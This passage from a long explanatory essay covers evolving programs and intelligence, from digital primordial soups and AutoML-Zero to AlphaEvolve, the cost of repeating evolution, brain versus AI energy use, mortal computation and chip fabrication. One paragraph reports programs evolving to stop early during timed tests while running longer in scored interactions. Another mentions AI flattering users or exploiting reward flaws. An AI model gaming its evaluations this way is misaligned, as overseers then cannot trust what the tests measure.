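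|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| New random programs, with every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New random programs, with instructions making up half the bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, plus a byte value that helps the copying start in the right place | 94,000 |

Random generation with a suitable mix of bytes therefore finds a copier faster than letting programs rewrite one another. Interaction still matters once a copier exists, because it cannot spread without other programs to overwrite. The table is also a small example of Hannun's trade-off. Two pieces of human knowledge about the language, the share of instructions and one useful number, cut the search about 300-fold.

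The first copier in these soups arises by chance, as it presumably did on Earth. How likely that is seems to depend heavily on the length of the shortest program that can copy itself, and nobody knows the equivalent length for chemistry. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a language in which a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier they could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that needed only 25 bytes, but no copier appeared in either language after billions of executions.

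Agüera y Arcas draws a much larger conclusion. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in the interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that intelligence "comes along with life" and that he was not sure the two were different. He reasons that anything that copies itself among other living things benefits from predicting what they will do. That may be true, but the soup experiments don't show it happening. When the team ran the soup on a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, better copiers replaced worse ones several times, and the improvement was in copying. The 2024 paper lists as an open question how much complexity can arise in such systems.

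Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the programs a task besides copying themselves. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 separate grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as *x*² + 3*x*. A program that got three test inputs right could interact with a partner in every round (apart from a small penalty for running slowly), while the others interacted in only 30% of rounds. Calculating correctly gave a program more chances to copy itself, but it still had to contain its own code for copying.

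Over a million rounds, the abilities to copy and to calculate both evolved from noise. The first copiers used all 32 bytes for copying and crowded out programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and they spread faster when calculation earned a reward. Running time counted against programs during the test but not during interactions, and in a minority of runs they evolved to stop early in the test and keep running in interactions.

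Programs in sealed grids never solved anything harder than a straight-line formula such as 3*x* + 2. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, programs also solved quadratic and cubic formulas, mostly by adapting solutions to easier ones. Cicala and colleagues then ran each task separately with the entire population, 32 times as many programs per task as before. These runs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. As in Avida, a larger search did not make up for the lack of simpler solutions to build on.

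The researchers also ran a version in which the computer did the copying. Programs in this version solved more of the harder tasks, since they could use all their memory for arithmetic and copying never went wrong. This supports Hannun's suspicion that discovering how to reproduce is not the part of evolution that matters most for intelligence. Cicala and colleagues attribute the ceiling they reached to the 32-byte limit and to programs having no way to solve a task together. In a larger setup with 64 grids, programs still managed only school algebra, with formulas up to *x*<sup>6</sup>.

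### Evolving a way to learn

Natural selection gave animals a capacity to learn, and Real and colleagues tried to evolve one in computer programs by scoring each program on how well it learned. Every program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. All three started empty, and evolution filled them with operations from high-school mathematics.

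Useful learning programs are extremely rare among random ones. When the task was to learn a straight-line relationship, about one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written method, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Evolution's advantage grew with the difficulty of the task, and random search found nothing when the relationship was not a straight line.

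In one experiment, a small neural network generated the correct answers, and the programs had to learn to reproduce them. When there was only one such task, evolution wrote the network's weights into the program. With 100 tasks that had different weights, this couldn't work, and evolution produced code for backpropagation, the method that trains almost all modern AI. The researchers had made this easier by fixing the length of each part of the program and allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

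The next experiment gave evolution more freedom, with far more operations to choose from and no fixed lengths. The programs had to learn to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs. On new photographs, the best evolved program was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network designed by hand and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The evolved program also learned by following a correctly calculated gradient. Evolution rediscovered tricks that engineers use, too. For instance, when there was little time for training, all 30 runs evolved a way to make large changes early and smaller ones later, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time.

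These results count somewhat against the claim that intelligence can be built only by variation and selection. Selection worked, but it produced gradient descent, which engineers already had.

AutoML-Zero stalled because of the language its programs were written in. The language had no loops, so evolution could produce a deeper network only by discovering each layer separately. It also could not express convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image and had been standard in image recognition for decades. By 2020, networks designed by people already scored over 99% on the harder version of the task, with ten kinds of object.

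### When a language model proposes the changes

Mutation was blind in all these experiments, but in the best-known recent systems a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind introduced one such system in its *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model reads some of the better ones and writes altered versions, which an automatic evaluator scores.

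Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, took 49.

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, so it can suggest changes an experienced programmer might try, such as a different search strategy. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users also provide a description of the problem and a starting program, and experts spent many months adjusting their goals until the system produced valid solutions. AlphaEvolve selects among ideas from a system that is already capable, so its successes are weak evidence on whether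 blind variation and selection could produce such a system.

Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale to businesses in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*), and customers still have to write the scoring rule. An open-source counterpart, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. According to *SpecEvo* (2026), another successor, EvoX, also evolves its own search policy, so it is a partial example of what Hannun calls a meta-evolutionary algorithm.

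It is unclear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls a language model once per step and keeps only the current best candidate instead of a population. The script broke ten records for fitting circles into a space, at a cost of $28. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code for recommending and ranking things. None of the developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues found that the ranking of strategies can reverse when the budget changes. If a language model does nearly as well with very little selection, its training accounts for most of the performance.

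Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes instead to drop gradient descent altogether. Programs would mutate blindly and compete for a limited supply of computational energy, with no goal set by people. Zare argues that such programs could not learn to flatter users or exploit flaws in a reward, because there would be no users and no reward. Zare acknowledges that the designer would still choose the rule for allocating energy. The proposal is theoretical so far, and blind mutation gives up the shortcuts that made AlphaEvolve practical.

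### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Evolution on Earth tested vastly more variants than any of these experiments. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the part of evolution that involved nervous systems. They counted neurons because testing how intelligently an animal behaves in a simulation requires simulating its brain.

About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10<sup>24</sup> in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Before farming, humans had less than a ten-millionth of that total. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so Shulman and Bostrom generously assume a billion years of evolution. To simulate that in one year, a computer would have to run 10<sup>25</sup> neurons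 at a billion times their normal speed, which takes as much computation as running 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at normal speed.

The answer then depends on how many operations each neuron needs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOPS is the number of these per second. The last column of the table assumes that current AI chips perform about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule in practice, a figure accurate only to the nearest power of ten. One exajoule (EJ) is 10<sup>18</sup> joules.

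| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP | Energy (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons simplified together | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
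| Realistic behaviour in each part of the neuron | about 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end doesn't. Their least demanding models use as little as a thousandth of the simple neuron's 1,000 FLOPS, or one operation per neuron per second. That gives a total of 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS, whereas 10<sup>31</sup> would mean one operation per neuron every 17 minutes. They most likely applied the thousandfold reduction twice, first to each neuron and then to the total.

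The correction strengthens their conclusion. They assumed that computers get ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would have taken the best supercomputers from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS in their day to about 10<sup>31</sup>, roughly the lower end they stated. Reaching 10<sup>34</sup> would take another 20 years.

In a 2020 report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment together performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. She put the total for evolution at about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which is close to the figure in the first row of the table.

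The largest training runs of 2026 probably used between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Companies rarely publish the number, so this is an extrapolation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the computing used to train the largest models has been growing four- or fivefold a year. Even the least demanding row of the table would take at least 30 trillion times as much computing as one of these runs.

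In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) estimated how much energy evolution itself used. He divided human ancestry into seven stages, from single cells to early humans. For each stage, he multiplied the energy an individual uses before it reproduces by the population size and the number of generations. His total was about 8,000 EJ, but it contains a unit-conversion error. For early humans, 46.5 million kilojoules × 1,000 individuals × 400,000 generations is 18.6 EJ, while his table lists 186 EJ. The other rows are also ten times too high, so his inputs give about 790 EJ, or roughly a year and a half of human energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ a year.

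Winfield offered this as a lower bound because it counts only direct ancestors, not the organisms they ate, fled from or competed with. His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, about 5.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> EJ. The least demanding simulation in the table would use about a twentieth of that, or nearly 600 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The simulation with the very simple single neurons would use 55 times the upper bound. Under the same assumption about chips, a 2026 training run uses at most about 0.01 EJ.

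Winfield gave a much lower figure for artificial evolution in *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014). He assumed that simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as a human's would take 0.1 EJ, then multiplied by a million to cover individuals, generations, species and failed attempts. This gives 100,000 EJ, or nearly 200 years of human energy use. He called the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is, since single populations in Avida tried over ten million variants just to evolve a logic function.

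The 0.1 EJ, on the other hand, looks too high. Winfield started from a simulated robot controller about as complex as a worm's nervous system, which took 100,000 tests and 9,000 kilojoules to evolve, or 90 joules per test. He thought a human-like brain would need 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> times as much energy per test, which is at most a thousandth of 0.1 EJ. He did expect more intelligent creatures to need longer tests, so part of the gap may be deliberate. Either way, the 100,000 EJ is only a rough illustration.

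### The cost of a world to evolve in

Shulman and Bostrom's range covers only brains. Real animals also had bodies and a physical world to live in, and a programmer would have to simulate both. Winfield cites an experiment that evolved the body shapes of virtual creatures so that they could cross ridged ice. Evolving that one behaviour took 100 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

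Simulating the environment could add almost no computation or an unachievable amount. Simulating every particle in an animal's surroundings would be impossible, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs anything close to that level of detail. They think an artificial environment that directly rewards reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, where fast instincts and sharp eyesight often matter more.

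The experiments with self-copying programs give this view only partial support. Avida's environment took very little computing to simulate, and programs in it evolved complex logic. But these programs, like the ones that calculated polynomials, evolved only what their environment rewarded. A simple world saves computing but also limits the abilities that selection can favor. For selection to produce general intelligence, someone would have to keep inventing harder problems or find a world that generates them.

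### What engineers could leave out

No engineer would repeat all of evolution. Much of it produced things that a programmer wouldn't need to develop, such as the molecules that supply cells with energy, since a computer can be plugged in. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it cannot use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. A programmer could avoid both kinds of waste and set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

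Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. Reducing the least demanding row of the table to the computation of a 2026 training run requires a saving of about 14 orders of magnitude. A saving of 10 would therefore leave evolved intelligence needing far more computation than such a run, while a saving of 25 would leave it needing far less. This also assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence. Because of the observation selection effect, no one can infer that just from the fact that it was enough on Earth.

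The experiments suggest that a simulation can leave out self-copying, since programs solved harder problems when the computer copied them. It apparently does need intermediate rewards, since no population evolved EQU without them. Winfield thinks it may also need much of the rest of nature. In his view, complexity comes from species adapting to one another and changing each other's surroundings, so engineers would need to evolve whole ecosystems, and nobody can work out how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to appear.

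The largest reduction in computing so far came from replacing blind mutation with gradient descent. Models trained this way can now prove new theorems, and training them took a tiny fraction of the computing that even the lowest estimate gives for evolution. But they also learned from text written by people, so evolution had already done some of the work they skipped.

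## Energy, fabrication and why digital hardware does not evolve

Gradient descent needs far less computing than a repeat of evolution would, but it still runs on chips that someone has to make and power. Hinton thinks nothing alive could have grown those chips. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), skips some steps of the argument, which go roughly like this:

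1. People can copy a program exactly only if every machine that runs it gives the same result.
2. Machines give the same result only if each of their billions of switches reliably ends up in the right one of its two states.
3. Heat disturbs the switches, and no two switches are quite alike. Engineers therefore keep the two states far apart, which takes energy, and make the switches as similar as they can, which takes precise manufacture.
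4. An animal has only the energy in its food, and its cells grow into place under loose chemical guidance, so it can afford neither.

The machines don't have to be physically identical. Each switch in a digital circuit compares the incoming voltage with a threshold and outputs a full-strength 1 or 0, so small differences disappear at every stage, whereas in an analog circuit they add up. Digital parts still can't vary too much, because a single voltage on the wrong side of the threshold can change the answer.

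### How much energy a reliable switch needs

Whenever a computer erases one bit (a single 0 or 1), it must give off a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out this limit in 1961. It is

*k*<sub>B</sub> × *T* × ln 2,

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

A switch that held its state with so little energy would be useless, since heat would flip it about half the time. The probability that heat pushes a switch over an energy barrier of height *E* is roughly *e*<sup>-*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*</sup>, so a modest increase in the barrier makes the switch much more reliable. If each of the roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Grok 4's training involves a thousand switches, the whole run involves nearly 10<sup>30</sup> switchings. Limiting the expected errors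 to about one would require a barrier of 69 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, about 100 times Landauer's limit.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the energy for adding two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules), which is some 220,000 times the limit for 32 bits. Some of the extra energy makes the chip faster, and some charges the wires between switches. Some is a safety margin, because the voltage has to be high enough for the weakest of billions of transistors. Precise manufacture therefore saves energy, and an organism that grew uneven transistors would need even more power than a factory-made chip.

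Moving numbers takes more energy than calculating with them. Fetching the two numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 65,000 times as much as adding them. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) gives a much smaller ratio of nearly 100. The two figures are compatible because the ratio depends on how far away the memory is and how demanding the calculation is, and because chips reduce the average fetching energy per calculation by reusing each number many times. A brain mostly avoids the problem because a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, both stores a connection's strength and applies it to the passing signal.

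### What precision costs

Analog computation uses less energy than digital when low precision is enough, but more when high precision is needed, according to a summary of Sarpeshkar's work in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012). *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) concluded that the most efficient design mixes the two.

This is because noise averages out slowly. To halve the random noise in an analog signal, a circuit has to average four times as many electrons or run four times as long, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy. A digital circuit gets an extra bit by adding another wire, so its energy use grows in proportion to the number of bits for addition and to the square of that number for simple multiplication. Each column in the table is scaled so that its energy at 4 bits equals 1, but the actual energy at 4 bits is much lower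 for analog.

| Precision | Levels it can distinguish | Analog | Digital addition | Digital multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 65,536 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 17 million | 4 | 16 |

The precision above which digital circuits use less energy than analog ones depends on the circuit, but engineers often put it at around 8 bits. Exact copying, unlike recognising a lion, needs high precision, or at least signals that a circuit can restore to exact values.

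Sarpeshkar's mixed design spreads a signal over many wires, each carrying a moderately noisy part of it, and he thinks the brain does something similar. A nerve cell adds up its inputs in an analog way, but the pulse it sends down its long fibre is all-or-nothing. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* describes these pulses as effectively digital. Calling brains analog is therefore a simplification. Evolution seems to have produced all-or-nothing signals for long distances, where noise would otherwise build up, and more efficient analog signals for local work.

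The ear shows how well such designs can perform. In *Efficient precise computation with noisy components*, Sarpeshkar (1997) estimated that the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sounds by pitch, covers twelve orders of magnitude in loudness using a few tens of microwatts. His analog electronic cochlea covered six orders of magnitude using just under half a milliwatt, so the biological cochlea covered a million times the range with perhaps a tenth of the power.

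### A brain, a training run and a data centre

A brain that uses 20 watts for 30 years consumes

20 W × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 30 years ≈ 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The 20 watts is a round figure. *Finding a roadmap* gives 20 watts for the cortex alone, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 15 watts for the whole brain and Sarpeshkar gives 12.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Epoch starts from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each drawing up to 700 watts. It then multiplies by 2.03 for the other electronics, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because the machines rarely run at full power. The chip-hour figure comes from vague public statements by xAI, so the true total could be quite different.

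Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating AI data centre in November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.4. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

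*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects estimates between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) for an ordinary chatbot answer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

| | Energy or power | Equivalent in 20-watt brains |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for 30 years | 5.3 MWh | 1 |
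| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 245 brains for 30 years |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | 59,000 brains for 30 years |
| One chatbot answer | 0.24–0.6 Wh | 1 brain for 43–108 seconds |
| Largest AI data centre (2026) | 1,037 MW | 52 million brains running at once |
| All data centres (2025) | 485 TWh | 2.8 billion brains for a year |

If the brain runs on 12 watts, Grok 4's training would equal the energy use of 98,000 brains instead of 59,000. Both figures cover only the final training run, and Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so the largest runs of 2026 probably used more than Grok 4's.

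The comparison makes digital training look more wasteful than it is, because a brain's 30 years of learning serve one person, while any number of people can use a trained model. If 100 million people used a model that took 310 GWh to train, each person's share would be 3.1 kWh, about what a brain uses in six and a half days. A model can already answer a question with less energy than a human brain would use. The brain alone uses 10 Wh when someone spends half an hour writing a page, many times what a chatbot uses to answer. Long tasks by AI agents may be an exception, as the IEA reports that they can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text queries.

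Comparing raw operations is harder. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites a rough equivalent of at least 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for the brain, but warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. At that rate, a brain would perform several thousand times as many operations per joule as a current AI chip. Each operation would still use about 50,000 times Landauer's limit, so the brain is also far above the physical minimum.

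*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argued in 2023 that an AI far beyond human ability was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, because running it on existing kinds of chip would take far more energy than civilisation can supply. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although total use keeps rising as people use AI for more and harder tasks.

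Energy is a real obstacle to growing a digital mind of the current kind. A person at rest runs on about 100 watts, which would not power a single H100. An elephant uses perhaps 2,000 watts, enough for two H100s, but one H100 would have needed 28,000 years to do Grok 4's training. Energy isn't an obstacle to growing a small digital circuit, since a pocket calculator runs on the light from a desk lamp. So for the first small steps towards digital hardware, Hinton's argument that it could not evolve has to rest almost entirely on fabrication.

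### Mortal computation

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a training method called the forward-forward algorithm. He wanted to know what would become possible if engineers gave up exact copying. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying signals by weights and adding the results. In an analog circuit, the signals can be voltages and the weights can be conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a component. If signals of 0.2 and 0.1 volts pass through components with conductances of 3 and 5 millisiemens, the currents are 0.6 and 0.5 milliamps, and they add up to 1.1 milliamps when the wires join. The circuit multiplies and adds in one step, whereas a simple digital circuit needs about 64 one-bit operations to multiply two 8-bit numbers.

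A component labelled 3 might really be 3.1, and might respond unevenly to higher voltages. Learning on the device itself can adjust to these quirks and even exploit them, but the resulting settings suit only that device, which makes the computation mortal.

Such a device can't easily learn by backpropagation, which requires an accurate mathematical model of what every component did. In the forward-forward algorithm, the network is given real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones, so no error signal has to travel backwards. On the small problems Hinton tried, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly worse on new examples. A year later, Hinton wrote in his MIT abstract that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

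Ororbia and Friston go further than Hinton and argue that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. They argue this because mortal computation saves energy and because they think intelligence comes from an organism's effort to keep itself alive. The energy savings are plausible, but the idea that intelligence depends on self-preservation looks less likely than it did in 2023, because digital models with no body to maintain can now complete software projects that would take a skilled person days.

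### What the extra energy buys

Because a digital model behaves the same way on every machine, its copies can pool what they learn. Suppose two copies start with identical weights and read different books. For one weight, set at 0.500, the first copy computes an increase of 0.040 from its book and the second computes a decrease of 0.010. The average change is an increase of 0.015, so both copies set the weight to 0.515. Once they have done this for every weight, the copies are identical again and each has learned from both books. Hinton's example has thousands of copies and datasets, which is how companies train large models.

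Two people can't do this, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in the other, so they have to talk. Jason vs the Noise (2026), a personal website, reports Hinton's figure of roughly 100 bits per sentence. This fits the 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries about one bit per letter. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can exchange 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits in one round of averaging. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey as many bits.

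That comparison exaggerates the difference in learning. Much of what copies exchange is redundant or noisy, and engineers can often compress it by a factor of several hundred without harming training. A good sentence may also let a listener infer much that it doesn't state. Even so, the speaker would need 25 years to convey one exchange compressed by a factor of 1,000.

The contrast between mortal and immortal computation is less sharp than the names suggest. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) defines a computation as immortal if it is built from a fixed set of basic operations that a class of machines can perform, and as mortal otherwise. He finds two possible readings of Hinton's idea. In the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details nobody outside the device knows. Someone who measured the device well enough could then copy what it had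 learned, so only the practical difficulty of measurement would make the computation mortal. In the second, the physics of the device does something that no standard computer program does, and copying might be impossible in principle.

Existing machines fit the first reading better. Engineers already train networks on digital computers and then load the weights into analog chips, with some loss of accuracy. Digital machines are also not perfectly reproducible, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change how it rounds them. Two runs of the same model may therefore differ slightly, yet averaging still works. To share weights, copies need only be similar enough for a given weight to do the same job in each. A well-made analog device might meet that requirement, but a brain couldn't because each brain grows its own wiring.

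### Analog and brain-like chips so far

If analog hardware is so much more efficient, companies with enormous electricity bills have good reason to build it, and several have tried. In 2023, IBM demonstrated an analog chip for speech recognition that stores weights in tiny pieces of material and calculates with them in place. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an analog computer that uses light. Another approach is neuromorphic chips, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells, though many of these are digital. Intel's Hala Point system, from 2024, uses at most 2,600 watts and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with about 80 billion neurons in a human brain.

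A machine that imitates the brain's signals is not necessarily as efficient as the brain. SpiNNaker is an early digital neuromorphic machine built in Manchester. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports that in a 2018 simulation of a small piece of cortex, SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules for each signal across a synapse, while an ordinary computer cluster running the same model used 5.8. Earlier tests of SpiNNaker with simpler networks had measured about 0.02 to 0.11 microjoules, so its energy use per signal depended heavily on the task.

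Leading AI models still train on digital chips. Converting signals between analog and digital form offsets some of the energy savings of analog hardware, and analog components drift with age and temperature. AI companies also found that networks work well with 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers, so new digital chips do much of their arithmetic at low precision, where analog chips should have the advantage. Networks evidently don't need great precision to be intelligent. They use digital hardware mainly because it allows reliable copying and backpropagation, and because an industry already exists to make it.

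### How people make a chip

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If all of them had to work, and failures were independent, a factory could make half its chips correctly only if fewer than one transistor in 100 billion failed. Manufacturers relax this requirement by including spare sections and switching off faulty ones, but it remains extreme. A brain, by contrast, can lose many cells without noticeable harm.

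Production starts with quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. An electric furnace at around 2,000 °C removes the oxygen. Chemical plants then turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and turn it back into a solid with less than about one foreign atom per billion. Manufacturers melt the purified silicon at over 1,400 °C, slowly pull out a single crystal as wide as a dinner plate, and slice it into wafers.

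The next stage is lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it and washes away part of the film. Other machines etch the exposed silicon, add metal or insulation, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The machines repeat this process for dozens of layers, each lined up with the one below to within a few nanometres. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which the lithography machine generates by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, in cleanrooms because a speck of dust can ruin it.

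A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, and no single company or country supplies everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use mirrors from Germany and parts from thousands of suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, even though the customers for it include trillion-dollar companies.

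Complexity alone is a weak reason to think something can't evolve. People used to make this argument about eyes, but biologists found useful intermediate stages. Some living things also build precise mineral structures. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build intricate glass shells in cold water, and certain bacteria grow chains of magnetic crystals of very uniform size. But the silicon in glass is still bonded to oxygen. Removing the oxygen and then nearly all other impurities requires conditions that would destroy a cell, and partly purified silicon offers a cell no obvious benefit.

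The first transistor grown by a living thing would also have to compete with nerve cells or something like them. In Avida, programs evolved complex logic only when simpler logic was already rewarded. Similarly, natural selection would favor a crude transistor only if it worked better than the switches cells already use, which repair themselves and take few resources to make.

Engineers reached the chip through small, useful steps, from mechanical relays through vacuum tubes and single transistors to circuits with a few parts, then billions. Each stage was useful enough to people to fund the next. But those people already had furnaces, mines and mathematics, and no stage had to build its successor from its surroundings.

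A genome would also be too small to list every part of a digital brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or 800 megabytes, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Genes therefore specify rules for growth, and chance and experience determine the details. A chip's design is repetitive too, and a compact program could describe much of it, but a factory puts each part exactly where the design specifies. Growth cannot place parts that precisely, so what each brain learns suits only that brain.

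### Life's own digital system

Life did evolve digital storage, though, billions of years ago. DNA is a string written in four chemical letters, each worth two bits, with no intermediate values. Each letter pairs with only one partner, so a copying enzyme adds a clean letter at every position, much as a digital circuit restores a weak signal. The enzyme picks the wrong letter about once in 100,000. It then removes most of its mistakes, and other enzymes repair most of the rest, leaving about one error in every billion to ten billion letters. The genetic code, which translates DNA into proteins, has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of the remaining errors don't change the protein.

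DNA even meets Hinton's test for immortality. Almost all living things use the same genetic code, so a bacterium given the human insulin gene can make human insulin. Genetic information is software that can run on different bodies and outlast them. Evolution presumably needed this information to be digital, because small copying losses accumulate over generations. An analog record that lost 1% of its signal with each copy would have less than 0.01% left after a thousand copies.

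Copying DNA doesn't take much energy. Adding a letter breaks two high-energy chemical bonds, releasing about 40 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* in total, or roughly 30 times Landauer's limit per bit (making the letters takes extra energy). By this measure, a cell uses far less energy to copy a bit than a chip uses to add one. But a bacterium copies only about 1,000 letters a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second.

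Hinton's statement that digital intelligence needs too much energy to evolve is therefore too broad if it refers to anything digital, but it holds for computation that is digital, fast and general enough to support the kind of intelligence people have built. Evolution used exact copying for inheritance, where the information changes little between generations, and not for what an animal learns. A parent's synapses change with experience, but nothing writes those changes into its eggs or sperm.

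### Could neural networks have evolved before people?

Cells might in principle compute with molecules instead of silicon. In *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation*, Bilokon (2024) asks, as a lighthearted thought experiment, whether neural networks could have evolved this way before humans did. He points out that in 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to solve a small route-finding puzzle with seven points. Researchers have since shown that networks of chemical reactions can, in theory, carry out any computation that a standard computer can. Bilokon suggests that something like a viroid, a tiny loop of infectious RNA, might carry a simple neural network.

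He argues that such a network would be easier to evolve than a human because it is simpler. He measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A neural network consists of the same unit repeated many times, so a few lines of code can describe it. A single unit already computes something, and adding more gives a larger working network, so its evolution would have useful intermediate stages.

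But those few lines describe a network before it has learned anything. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, about 2,500 times as much space as the human genome. Its training program is short, but training also requires an enormous collection of human text. A viroid has only a few hundred letters, enough to store only about fifty 16-bit weights, and it can't reproduce without a host cell.

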